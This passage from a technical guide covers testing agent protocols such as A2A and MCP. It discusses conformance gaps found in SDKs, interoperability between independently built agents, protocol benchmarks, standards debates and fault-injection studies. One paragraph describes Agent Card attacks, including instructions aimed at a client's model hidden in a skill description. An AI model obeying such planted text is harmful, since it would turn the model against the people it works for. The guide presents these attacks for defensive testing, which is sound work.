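The kit's documentation covers version 0.3.0 of A2A, but version 1.0 renamed the methods and states and changed how programs recognise each type of object. Passing the tests for 0.3.0 is therefore weak evidence that an agent conforms to version 1.0. The second part of Ghumare's guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), recommends three tools for version 1.0: a web inspector that shows the raw messages and a validation report, the Integration Testing Kit that the project runs on its own SDKs, and samples that test a new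 server with both old and new clients.

### Malformed input and refusals

A test suite that sends only valid messages cannot detect an implementation's failure to reject invalid ones. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the official Python and TypeScript SDKs for MCP against the protocol's November 2025 revision. Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite and every required check in an independent one. The researchers nevertheless confirmed that the Python SDK did not enforce 13 rules and the TypeScript SDK did not enforce 19. Seven of these gaps appeared in both SDKs, making 25 distinct gaps, which the SDKs' developers reproduced.

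Their method has three stages.

1. A program compares the machine-readable part of the specification with the SDK's own data definitions. It looks for missing checks on required fields, number ranges, allowed values, lengths and formats.
2. For rules written in prose, another program finds the relevant functions in the SDK. GPT-5.5 reads them and votes three times on whether a required check is missing.
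3. The researchers' system tests each suspected gap, usually by passing invalid data to the real SDK. A gap counts only if further evidence confirms it.

One field in MCP must be a number between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1001. In other cases, an SDK filled in a default for a missing required field, so the receiving program could not tell that the message had been invalid. Most of the gaps were less serious, and 19 of the 27 findings from the first stage concerned the format of web addresses and similar identifiers.

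The final stage was essential for the rules written in prose, because it confirmed only five of the 39 violations GPT-5.5 suspected. In one rejected case, the function GPT-5.5 had read did not check that a connection was ready, but an outer layer of the SDK had already refused the request. Reading the code near a rule therefore helps with choosing tests, but it is too unreliable to replace running them.

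A test client that uses the same SDK as the server can also hide the server's faults, because it may block invalid messages before they are sent. Sun and colleagues avoided this by sending raw requests without any SDK. They sent three harmless malformed values to 32 public TypeScript servers from companies including Google, Microsoft and Adobe. All 32 accepted two malformed web addresses during the opening exchange.

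The third value was a malformed identifier for a resource, such as a document. Of the 21 servers that could handle such requests, 15 rejected the identifier as malformed, five searched for the resource and reported that they could not find it, and one accepted the request. A test that counted any error as a pass would have marked 20 servers as correct instead of 15. The five that searched had passed invalid data to their application code. In another program, this could do harm.

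An error code no longer always shows whether the server searched for a resource. Under the July revision, a server returns −32602, the standard JSON-RPC code for invalid parameters, when a resource is missing, and it might return the same code for a malformed identifier. The tester then needs the server's trace to tell which happened.

Ghumare advises A2A servers to refuse a request in the same way whether the task does not exist or belongs to another customer, because different responses would let a stranger discover which tasks exist. To test this, the invoice team can create a task, confirm that its owner can read it, and then request it with another customer's credentials. The response should be identical to the one for a made-up task number.

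Clients also have to reject some messages, and a faulty client may reject too many. Under the July revision, MCP servers can mark certain tool arguments for copying into headers. If a mark is invalid, a client using HTTP MUST exclude that tool and keep the valid ones, according to the proposal published by Model Context Protocol. A good test offers the client nine valid tools and one with an invalid mark, then checks that exactly the nine valid tools remain.

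MCP already required servers to reject an unsupported protocol version with status 400, but the official Ruby SDK never read the version header and accepted even "not-a-version". A single request with an invalid version would have exposed the bug, which koic (2026) fixed in May 2026 in *Validate MCP-Protocol-Version header in StreamableHTTPTransport*.

Tests should also cover the end of a connection. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026), a study of repairs to MCP programs, concludes that testing only a successful start is insufficient, because developers also had to repair cancellation, background work and shutdown. A cancellation test has to match the type of connection. Model Context Protocol (2026) specifies that a client cancels a request to a local server by sending a message, but cancels one over HTTP by closing the response stream. The repair study also recommends that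 local servers keep log messages out of the channel that carries MCP messages, and that developers test the configuration examples they publish, since users copy them.

### AgentRFC and AgentConform

Individual tests cover only the sequences that someone thought of. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to search for the others. Its checker, AgentConform, works in five steps.

1. The researchers extract every rule that affects behavior or security, with its source and its level of requirement. For MCP, they found 37 rules in eight documents.
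2. They turn each rule into a structured record of who may act, under what conditions and with what effect. Records for normal actions, accidents such as an expired password, and attacks stay separate.
3. A program translates the records into TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems that change step by step.
4. A model checker, a program called TLC, explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. If a security property fails in any of them, it returns the sequence of steps that led there.
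5. AgentConform replays that sequence as a test on real software.

One of the 11 security properties limits delegation. An agent *A* may pass on to an agent *B* only powers that *A* originally had:

*delegated*(*A*, *B*) ⊆ *original*(*A*)

If the invoice team's orchestrator can read invoices but not pay them, no chain of requests through the coder and reviewer should let it grant permission to pay them. The model checker tries every such chain, whereas a person might test two or three.

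The search has to stay small because the number of possible delegation patterns grows quickly. Three agents and two powers give six ordered pairs of agents and four possible sets of powers for each pair, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 patterns. Five agents and four powers give 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴. Zheng and Zhang used two or three agents and two powers. A violation found at that size is real within the model, but finding none would not prove that a larger system is safe.

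Researchers checked 11 properties in each of five protocols, including MCP and A2A, and found violations in 33 of the 55 checks. Many of the properties come from the researchers' own security model, so a violation does not necessarily mean that a protocol's rule was broken. The researchers distinguish four kinds of finding.

| What the specification contains | Example | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|
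| A MUST | MCP requires servers to sanitize tool outputs, and the reference SDK did not | The implementation does not conform |
| A SHOULD | MCP recommends that credentials expire | The implementation lacks recommended hardening |
| Nothing on the subject | A2A does not limit the powers that agents delegate | The protocol's design leaves a gap |
| A whole area left vague | The Agent Negotiation Protocol barely defines how a session ends | The specification is incomplete |

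The distinction determines who should fix a problem. An SDK's maintainers can fix code that violates a MUST. But A2A sets no limit on delegation, so an SDK without one does not violate the specification. Either the specification should add a limit or the builder should set one in the orchestrator. Zheng and Zhang do not report how many of the 33 violations fall into each category.

They also modelled five ways of connecting protocols or servers and found violations of 20 of 21 properties. A weakness in one protocol can pass through the program that bridges it to another and give an agent there more authority than anyone granted. No specification they examined sets security rules for such bridges. An invoice team that uses both MCP and A2A has the same kind of connection inside its own agents, so it should check permissions again wherever a tool's output leads to a request to another agent.

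The results are preliminary. AgentConform ran 42 tests on reference SDKs and servers, but Zheng and Zhang describe this part of the work as ongoing and are withholding the detailed findings until the developers have had time to respond. Because people interpreted the specifications by hand, the checker has separate labels for violations that come from a mistaken model or an ambiguous text. Some of the MCP results need repeating for the current revision. For example, one property requires a server to cancel credentials when a session closes, but MCP no longer has protocol-level sessions.

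### Valid messages and wrong answers

An agent can obey every rule of its protocol and still do the job badly. Suppose the coder sends the reviewer a valid A2A Message asking it to check the March total in euros. The reviewer's server accepts the Message, moves the Task from submitted to working to completed, and returns an Artifact in the right format. In that Artifact, the reviewer approves a total that mixes euros and dollars. Every conformance test passes, because the tests check the messages and the Task's states but not the arithmetic.

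The specifications leave meaning open on purpose. An Agent Card describes each skill with a name, tags and examples, but Ghumare points out that A2A does not define what these mean. A card may list "invoice review" without specifying whether that includes exchange rates. The builder still has to use a language model or their own rules to choose which agent receives a task. SEP-2484 likewise allows a proposal's author to leave out requirements that cannot be observed through the protocol.

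The builder therefore needs separate tests of whether an agent understands its messages. A simple test sends two valid messages that differ in a single fact. The invoice team could send the reviewer the same program and invoices twice, asking for the total in euros the first time and in dollars the second. If the reviewer approves the same figure both times, it has ignored the currency, even though its server handled both messages correctly.

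## Checking that independently built agents work together

Two implementations of a protocol can both follow its specification and still be unable to exchange messages. A2A has three bindings: JSON-RPC, gRPC and plain HTTP with JSON. If the invoice team's orchestrator supports only gRPC and another company's reviewer offers only JSON-RPC, they have no binding in common. Both agents would still pass their conformance tests, so someone has to connect them to find the problem.

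### Three levels of interoperability

Agents can fail to work together at three levels, and failures become harder to notice from the first to the third.

| Level | What both sides must share | Example of a mismatch | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | How to write and read a message | One side sends `working`, the other expects `TASK_STATE_WORKING` | An error, usually on the first exchange |
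| Behavior | How to react to states, errors and delays | The client waits for a Task, but the server replies with a single Message | A timeout or a lost answer |
| Meaning | What a request or result commits each side to | "Completed" means "review finished" to one side and "program approved" to the other | A normal run with a wrong result |

Agents can behave differently even when they follow the same protocol. Ghumare explains that an A2A server may answer a simple request with a Message and never create a Task. By default, a request stays open until the Task ends or pauses, so a client that expects a quick acknowledgement may time out during a 20-minute review. Servers may also deliver the same notification twice, and a client that pays an invoice each time it is notified would pay twice.

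Mismatches of meaning cause silent failures. Suppose the orchestrator's developers built it for company A's reviewer, which ends a Task as "failed" when it rejects a program. They then switch to company B's reviewer.

1. The orchestrator sends a program that adds dollars and euros together.
2. The new reviewer finds the error and writes "Rejected: dollar invoices not converted" in the Artifact.
3. It marks the Task as "completed", because it has finished the review.
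4. The orchestrator takes "completed" to mean approval and delivers the wrong total.

Every message was valid, and the reviewer worked correctly. The fix is to stop using the Task's state as the verdict. The two companies could instead require a `verdict` field in every Artifact, and the orchestrator could treat a missing verdict as a rejection.

An industry can agree on such definitions in a profile, a set of extra rules on top of a shared protocol. Dave and colleagues propose one for nuclear licensing, in which an A2A Agent Card declares which proceedings an agent may take part in and Tasks include points where a person must decide. They describe a human review that slowed while the reactor's designer and the regulator debated whether particular events required mitigation, because the term "credible events" had no clear definition.

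### When the two sides use different versions

Upgrading from A2A version 0.3 to 1.0 can break communication between agents that previously worked together. A client must state its A2A version in a header on every request, and the server treats a request without that header as version 0.3. If a client adopts the new message format but omits the header, the server will interpret its messages using the old format.

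A client still on 0.3 receives `VersionNotSupportedError` from a server that offers only 1.0. Ghumare recommends fixing this on the server by listing a second interface for 0.3 in the Agent Card and turning on the SDK's compatibility mode.

Different versions can remain in use together for months. The 1.0 specification froze on 12 March 2026, but the JavaScript SDK's version of it was not generally available until 22 July. The project maintains SDKs in six languages, and Ghumare warns that they are not released at the same time.

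### How many pairs there are

A shared protocol reduces the number of adapters but not the number of pairs that can fail. If *n* products must all work with one another without a shared protocol, each pair needs its own adapter, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. With a shared protocol, each product needs only one adapter, or *n* in total.

Each of the *n* products may still act as client or server with every other product, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) cases to test. If *v* versions of each product are in use, there are *n*(*n* − 1)*v*² cases.

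| Products | Private connectors | Adapters for a shared protocol | Tests, one version each | Tests, two versions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 30 | 120 |
| 12 | 66 | 12 | 132 | 528 |

The protocol still saves work because one test script can serve every pair, but supporting multiple versions and bindings increases the number of tests. If all six A2A SDKs supported two versions and three bindings, connecting each SDK to the other five would take 360 tests (30 ordered pairs × 4 version combinations × 3 bindings).

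Most systems need far fewer tests than the full set. In a hierarchy, the invoice team's orchestrator talks to the planner, the coder and the reviewer, but those three never contact one another, so only three of the six possible pairs need testing. Upgrades also need only some of the tests. If six products each have two versions in use, a new release of one product takes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 tests, covering both versions of the other five in both directions.

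### Testing a pair

1. List the pairs to support, with the exact version of each product, the binding and the side that starts the exchange. Traces of real runs show which agents call one another. Make every other combination fail with a clear error.
2. Test each pair in both directions wherever either agent can start an exchange. Sending and receiving usually rely on different code, so success one way proves little about the other.
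3. Cover more than the successful case. The set should include a failed task, a pause for input, a cancellation, a task that outlasts the usual timeout and a duplicate notification. Ghumare also suggests closing the client partway through a task to check that notifications still arrive.
4. Include requests with a known correct outcome, such as a faulty program that the reviewer must reject, and check what the orchestrator does with the answer.
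5. Save the raw messages, headers and order of each exchange as a regression fixture, a recording to reuse in later tests. Send the recorded requests to each new server and the recorded responses to each new client. Compare states, error codes and verdicts, and ignore identifiers, timestamps and wording.
6. Repeat the live tests whenever either side changes its SDK, protocol version, model or standing instructions.

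Fixtures are easy to run because they need only one of the two agents, but they preserve the other agent's old behavior. If company B changes what "completed" means, the orchestrator will still pass against last month's recording. A supplier may update its agent without notice, so running a small set of live tests every night is worth the effort.

One run is enough to check a fixed error code, but checking a model's judgment requires repeated runs. Nobody appears to have measured how many failures pair testing prevents.

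### Testing what an agent advertises

An orchestrator often chooses an agent by reading its description, so it sends work to the wrong agent if the description is false. In A2A, this description is an Agent Card, which lists technical features, such as streaming, and skills, such as "multi-currency invoice review".

Conformance suites already test the technical features that a card declares. The tester should also request each undeclared feature and check that the agent returns the correct error. For example, an agent that does not declare push notifications must return `PushNotificationNotSupportedError`.

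Skills need a test with known answers. The invoice team could give the reviewer ten correct programs and ten with a planted currency error. A reviewer that approves everything would get half of the programs right, so the two groups need separate scores. The examples on the card are a poor test because the supplier chose them, and Ghumare compares them to product copy.

Tool descriptions in MCP need the same kind of test. Suppose the schema for `get_rate` includes a date. The tester should request the rate for a past date when it differed clearly from today's. A server that ignores the date and returns today's rate still sends a valid response, so the tester must compare the result with the known rate to catch the error.

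A digital signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it, but the client still has to decide whether to trust that holder, and the card's claims may be false anyway. Ghumare describes two attacks that use cards. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker puts instructions aimed at the client's model in a skill's description. The orchestrator should therefore verify the signature and still treat the card's text as untrusted input.

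### ProtocolBench

The choice of protocol may affect reliability. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in October 2025, compares A2A with three other protocols for communication between agents.

- The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), from IBM, follows the style of ordinary web services.
- The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a cryptographic identity and encrypts messages from end to end.
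- Agora lets agents agree on a routine for an exchange and refer to it by a hash.

The researchers kept the agents, prompts, model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) and hardware the same, and changed only the communication code. They used four scenarios.

- **GAIA:** a planner and its team answer questions about documents, and a language model judges the results.
- **Streaming Queue:** a coordinator distributes 1,000 questions among four workers.
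- **Fail-Storm Recovery:** eight agents in a ring search one another's documents. Every two minutes, the test program kills three of them, and they try to reconnect two seconds later.
- **Safety Tech:** two AI doctors discuss ten medical cases while the test program tries attacks such as replayed messages and invalid certificates.

| Measure | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, average number of successful tasks | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
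| GAIA, quality from 1 to 5 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| Streaming Queue, mean response time | 9.70 s | 9.66 s | 11.36 s | 13.14 s |
| Streaming Queue, total time | 40.5 min | 40.3 min | 47.4 min | 55.0 min |
| Fail-Storm, answer rate after failures as a share of the rate before | 99% | 92% | 87% | 81% |
| Fail-Storm, recovery time | 8.00 s | 8.05 s | 8.00 s | 8.00 s |
| Safety Tech, protections present out of five | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

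A2A did best on GAIA and kept the largest share of its answer rate after agents failed. The speed difference between A2A and ACP was well within chance. ANP and Agora were slower than both but had all five protections. Answer rates in Fail-Storm were only about 15% even before any agent failed, and the researchers treat them as a sign that messages were getting through, not as a measure of correct answers.

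Du and colleagues also built ProtocolRouter, which picks a protocol for a whole scenario or for each part of a system. It first rules out protocols that lack a required feature, such as end-to-end encryption. It then chooses among the rest based on the preferred style of interaction and, optionally, past performance. They tested it on 60 written scenarios with one to five parts each. With performance data, it chose correctly for 82% of the parts and got every part right in 63% of scenarios. For scenarios with five parts, it got every part right in 25%.

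In live runs, the router raised the average number of successful GAIA tasks from 9.29 with A2A to 9.90 and cut recovery time in Fail-Storm from 8.00 to 6.55 seconds.

### Protocols or implementations?

The router's results suggest that much of the variation does not come from the protocols. In Fail-Storm, the router chose A2A, yet it recovered 1.45 seconds faster than A2A had on its own. That gap is about 30 times the 0.05-second difference among the four protocols. In Streaming Queue, the router chose ACP, and the standard deviation of response times rose from 1.1 to 2.9 seconds.

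The gain on GAIA is also hard to attribute to the protocols. In 144 of 165 recorded runs, the router used only Agora and ACP, the two protocols with the fewest successes when used alone. Du and colleagues argue that each protocol suited its part of the work, but chance or differences in the surrounding code could also explain the gain.

Encoding and decoding messages explains very little of the difference in response times. With four workers, it took 0.13 milliseconds per message for ACP and 4 milliseconds for Agora, but their mean response times differed by about 3.5 seconds. Session setup may explain some of the rest, but the study does not measure it separately. The fastest ANP response took 0.24 seconds, while no ACP or A2A response took less than 6.8 seconds. Because the same model was answering the same questions, this gap suggests that some ANP requests ended early or skipped the model.

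A repeat of the speed test with two other models gave "end-to-end" times of 0.1 to 4 milliseconds. No large model answers that quickly, and these times are nearly the same as the encoding times, so they cannot confirm the difference of several seconds.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of retry handling. The main text says each protocol kept its own retry mechanism, but the appendix says the researchers disabled these and used one shared recovery layer. If the appendix is right, Fail-Storm largely tested shared code. Configuration affected the security results too, because the researchers had given Agora strict encryption settings, whereas ANP includes end-to-end encryption by design.

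The study tested only one SDK for each protocol, so its results don't show whether a difference comes from the protocol or its implementation. The researchers planned to compare several implementations and expected the rankings to hold. If two independent A2A implementations differed as much as A2A and ACP do, the ranking would reflect the quality of the software rather than the protocols. The results are also dated, because the study used version 0.3.3 of the A2A SDK and ACP merged into A2A in August 2025. A builder would learn more by timing the two products they plan to connect while triggering the failures that matter to their system.

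### The case for and against a common standard

The main argument for a common standard is that it would replace many private connectors. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, one implementer said that dozens of agent frameworks each carry messages in their own way. The draft minutes, IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), record the complaint as an "n-squared" problem of custom connecting code.

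Dave and colleagues estimate how much money and time a shared protocol could save in nuclear licensing. Their baseline is $89 million and 42 months per review. They project that this would fall to $54–74 million and 21 months if each side used its own agents without a shared protocol, and to $21–44 million and 15 months with a shared protocol. No completed review has tested these projections.

A common standard also spreads defects. Sun and colleagues tested 32 public MCP servers and found that all of them lacked a check on web addresses. A defect in a private connector affects only the two systems it connects.

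Standards tend to include only what the members of a standards body can agree on. A2A does not define what skills mean or the format of the field that identifies a customer. Features can also be lost when two protocols are connected. Du and colleagues point out that ANP's encryption guarantees do not automatically carry over into an A2A or ACP link.

Early standardisation could lock in a design that turns out to be wrong. MCP removed its protocol-level sessions in July 2026, and version 1.0 of A2A broke every parser written for 0.3. Both changes would have been harder if regulations or long contracts had required the older versions. Five days before the new MCP revision appeared, proponents presented a session layer for agents at the IETF meeting. One participant asked how it would work with a protocol that was dropping sessions, and another suggested waiting for a proof of concept and then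 filling the gaps.

The votes at that meeting reflected both views. Participants agreed by 155 to 30 that the need for interoperability was clear, and favored forming a working group by 154 to 51. But they rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. While 137 people offered to write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the protocols. The votes were not binding, and the organizers sent the scope back to a mailing list for revision.

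The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme for agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that the ecosystem could fragment and adoption could slow if agents cannot work together. The programme page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), promises gap analyses, voluntary guidelines and work to reduce barriers to interoperable protocols. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* describes a related project on adoption in healthcare, finance and education.

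NIST has also begun a series of posts on how agents prove their identity and obtain permission to act. The second post is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). A reviewer's identity determines whether other agents should accept its message, but they still need another way to establish what it means by "completed".

Several other bodies are active, including the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Flanagan (2026) found in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that there is less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. One IETF group is working on how publishers state whether AI systems may use their content, and another on how automated programs authenticate themselves to websites.

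For now, a builder can use A2A and MCP for format and behavior, and keep the code that handles these protocols in one replaceable module. A written agreement with each supplier should define terms such as "completed", and each definition should have a pair test.

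## Injecting faults to see how the system responds

The invoice team could pass every conformance and pair test and still deliver a wrong total when the exchange-rate service fails. Such failures may be rare, so engineers use fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault at a chosen point to see how the system responds. Hardware engineers have long used it. Gupta traces chaos engineering, the version for live software, to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that broke parts of the company's service to check that the rest kept working.

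### Running the experiment

Suppose the owner wants to know what happens when the planner's list reaches the coder without its last item.

1. Decide in advance what counts as a good response. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, a page of advice from Amazon's cloud business, recommends written criteria for each scenario and fault injection at least once a month. The criteria cover which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take.
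2. Record a fault-free baseline. Leave the injector in place but let it pass everything on unchanged, so that its side effects appear in both sets of runs.
3. Choose a boundary, which can be a model call, a tool call or a message between agents.
4. Choose a fault and how long it lasts. A single timeout tests whether an agent tries again. A permanent one tests whether it finds another way or admits that it cannot finish.
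5. Run the same tasks with the fault and confirm that it took effect.
6. Compare the two sets of runs, with enough repetitions to separate the fault's effect from chance.

Every boundary can have loud and silent faults. A loud fault produces an error or an obvious gap, while a silent fault leaves something that looks normal.

| Boundary | Loud fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The provider returns a rate-limit error | The reply stops a third of the way through |
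| Tool call | `get_rate` times out | `get_rate` returns last month's rate |
| Message | The planner's list never arrives | The list arrives without its last item |

Seyedghorban and colleagues built all three loud faults into their tracing tool, llmmas-otel, which also labels the affected span with the kind of fault. The labels are worth keeping because faults are hard to recognise afterwards. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removed such labels from traces and asked language models which of ten kinds of fault each run contained. The best model was right 24.8% of the time.

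A scheduled fault may not occur during a test run. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed an injector between single agents and their MCP tools. No fault occurred in 12% of the runs that should have contained one, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. For example, one agent did every unit conversion from memory. Excluding these fault-free runs raised the average loss in task score from 60% to 67%.

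Researchers often measure a fault's effect by taking the tasks that succeeded without it and counting how many fail with it. This can overstate the effect when results vary from run to run. Suppose every run has an 80% chance of success and the fault does nothing. About 20% of the tasks that succeeded in the baseline will still fail the second time, and the fault will appear to have caused those failures. A second set of fault-free runs, scored in the same way, shows how much of the loss is due to chance.

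For a single request, the owner can simply compare success rates with and without the fault, as when testing a repair.

### Faults in the messages between agents

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements of agent teams in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including website administration, online shopping and software repair. A worker agent carried out each task and passed on its evidence, such as data it found on a website.

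- In the chain, a planner instructs the worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a fourth agent makes the final decision.
- In the hierarchy, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence and decides.
- The "flat" team is the chain with one extra link, which carries the worker's evidence straight to the agent that decides. Its members do not all read one another's messages, as they would in a flat group of the usual kind.

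The main experiment injected six types of fault. One dropped a request to the worker. The other five dropped the worker's evidence, delayed it, removed part of it, altered its content or replaced it with an old message. The researchers compared each faulty run with a matching fault-free run. They scheduled 16,200 faults and confirmed from the traces that 15,882 had taken effect.

Of those 15,882 runs, 80.2% failed. The flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, the chains 3.3% and the hierarchies 3.2%. The overall failure rate roughly averages these three very different results, so it predicts little about any one system. It also reflects a strict test of success, since for some tasks a correct answer counted only if the expected evidence supported it.

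Zhou and colleagues had full detection records for about two-thirds of the failures (8,335). The agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble in 20.7% of these, though the share depended heavily on the fault.

| Injected fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence incomplete | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered instead | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
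| Evidence lost or late | 0% |

The program detects a missing message because an agent is left waiting for it, but it passes on an incomplete message that is still readable, and the next agent works with what it receives. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence. The team's final answer was still correct, and the run failed only because the test was strict. The 76.2% figure therefore includes some runs in which a user would have received the right answer with insufficient support.

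### Why the extra path helped

The flat team's advantage was almost entirely limited to faults that occurred after the worker had produced its evidence. When the evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, the flat team succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the chain or the hierarchy, because a second copy reached the final agent directly. When the evidence was altered on the way, the advantage was about 42 points. But when the fault affected the request to the worker or the result of one of the worker's actions, the three designs differed by less than one point, because both copies of the evidence depended on the same missing information.

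The experiment favored the extra path because five of the six faults affected the evidence, and the direct link carried a copy made before the injector could alter it. A test with more faults at the start of the work would have shown a much smaller advantage. The result supports the conclusion that a second route helps if it carries the needed information and the fault does not reach it, but not that flat designs are better in general.

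A team can also recover if it gets another chance to look at the website. On website administration tasks with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the chain still succeeded 72% of the time after losing one result from the website, but never after losing the final evidence. The agents worked through pages in a loop, so they often received more data after a loss. In 82 of 110 runs with a chain or hierarchy, they later received another table of data, and 74 of these runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed. The worker handed over its final evidence after the loop had ended, so no agent looked at the website again.

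The most damaging fault also changed with the task. In the flat team, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping tasks and 3.1% of software repairs to fail, while incomplete evidence caused 53.0% of shopping tasks and 100% of software repairs to fail. A builder who tests one fault on one kind of task therefore learns little about other faults or other tasks.

Adding the extra path rescued far more failures than changing the model. Across 1,408 matched cases, the extra path rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures, while switching to another of the three models rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%. The extra path mainly removed loud failures. In the runs with full records, it cut the failure rate from 94.6% for the chain to 32.1%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%, so they made up about half of the remaining failures.

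### What each protection recovered

In a separate set of 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. The first protects actions by resending lost messages and discarding duplicates. The second protects evidence by checking that it is complete and consistent, and fetching it again from the source if it is not.

| Injected fault | Success without protection | Success with protection | What recovered it |
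|---|---|---|---|
| Message lost | 0% | 100% | Sending it again |
| Message delivered twice | 0% | 100% | Discarding the duplicate |
| Evidence incomplete | 55.6% | 100% | Checking and fetching again |
| Evidence with the wrong identity | 50.0% | 100% | Checking and fetching again |
| Old message delivered instead | 100% | 100% | No protection needed |

Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, protecting actions rescued 67.9% and protecting evidence rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap. A team that only adds retries would still accept a list with an item missing. Each mechanism was tested on the faults it was designed for, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. On a set of discussion-forum tasks, the evidence check raised success from 44.4% with incomplete evidence and 33.3% with altered evidence to 77.8% in both cases, the same rate as without any fault.

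Fetching the evidence again works only if the second delivery is uncorrupted. Protection rescued all 18 runs of the chain when the researchers corrupted only the first delivery, but none when they corrupted the repeat deliveries too. The flat team still succeeded in all 18 runs because of its direct link, until the fault affected that link too.

A correct final result can hide errors that a check would catch. In one group of tests, the flat team succeeded in every run with an injected fault, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent accepted incorrect evidence. The evidence check removed these errors. Fetching again only when a check failed also saved two web requests per fault-free run, or 13% to 15% of the total, compared with always fetching twice.

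### Faults inside agents and their instructions

A message can also be wrong before an agent sends it. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 kinds of fault in three ways, none of which required changing the agents' code.

| Method | What it changes | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Editing prompts | An agent's standing instructions or the user's request | Confused roles, blind trust in another agent, contradictory requests, vague requests |
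| Rewriting responses | An agent's output, tool call or memory, on its way to the next step | Unworkable plan, missing constraint, invented facts, wrong tool, wrong argument, malformed argument, lost memory, overloaded context |
| Rerouting messages | How often a message arrives, and where | Loops back to the sender, floods of copies, delivery to unrelated agents |

The tests covered three systems. MetaGPT, the simulated software company in the MAST study, wrote code in a fixed sequence of stages. Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and a judge agent sent answers back for revision when it found errors. In Camel, two agents shopped online by talking to each other. The robustness score is the share of the tasks a system solved without a fault that it still solved when a fault was injected.

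Jia and colleagues sort the ways in which these systems recovered into four tiers.

- At the mechanism level, the system's structure repairs the fault, for instance through a review loop or an automatic retry.
- At the rule level, ordinary code recognises a known pattern, such as a repeated message, and filters it out.
- At the prompt level, an agent's instructions are clear enough to keep it on course.
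- At the reasoning level, the model itself notices that something is wrong and works out what was meant.

The first two tiers were reliable where they applied. When an agent called a tool wrongly, any mechanism that responded fixed the call, although the whole task then succeeded as little as 61% of the time. MetaGPT's filters caught every flood, loop and misdirected message, and its robustness stayed above 93%. Zhou and colleagues measured heavy losses, but they tested missing or wrong messages, while MAS-FIRE tested superfluous ones. Invented facts and contradictory requests have no format that gives them away, so they usually passed through the first two tiers and left recovery to the model.

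The closed loop in Table-Critic explains the study's most prominent result, that closed-loop designs neutralised over 40% of the faults that broke linear workflows. When the researchers made a plan unworkable, MetaGPT's later stages built on it, and its robustness score fell to 44% with the model DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic's judge rejected the bad work and triggered another attempt, which kept its score above 89%. The "over 40%" appears to be this gap of about 45 percentage points. With GPT-5, MetaGPT scored 56%, so the gap was smaller. The two systems also did different work, and a bad plan may matter less when answering a question about a table than when writing a program.

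These scores have the problem described earlier, because Jia and colleagues ran each task only once per condition. Camel solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks without a fault. If its results varied a lot from run to run, many of those successes would have become failures on a second attempt even without a fault, so its score of about 67% after losing information may exaggerate the harm.

Some of the lowest scores came from prompts that no agent could have followed correctly. One fault changed "Sort by revenue descending" to a request to organise the data appropriately. An agent that receives only the vague version can only guess or ask, and some systems gave it no way to ask. Before trying a better model, a builder who sees a low score for this fault should give the agent a way to ask the user what they meant.

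### When stronger models did worse

GPT-5 outperformed DeepSeek-V3 on all three systems without faults, and it often tolerated faults better. When the researchers inserted invented facts into MetaGPT's work, GPT-5 retained 45% of its fault-free successes and DeepSeek-V3 retained 23%. MetaGPT stores all messages in a shared pool, so GPT-5 could compare a suspicious statement with the original task.

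The order reversed in Table-Critic when the researchers told the judge to trust the other agent's answers without checking them, then put errors into those answers. GPT-5 followed the instruction, so the loop never started, and its robustness score was 6%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 71% because it often ignored the instruction and questioned the answers.

Jia and colleagues recommend that agents check instructions against their own reasoning before acting on them. But a model that ignores some instructions is a poor safeguard, because it may also ignore good ones. GPT-5 followed the faulty configuration, so the obvious fix is to correct the configuration. It is safer to enforce a judge's checks in the orchestrator's code, where a bad prompt cannot disable them.

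Larger size alone did not clearly help against broken tools either. Iannillo and colleagues compared how much of their fault-free score two open-weight models from the same family kept, one with 20 billion parameters and the other with 120 billion. They found no sign that the larger model kept more, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Both studies used models that are no longer among the strongest, so a team would have to repeat the comparison with its own models.

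### One second of delay

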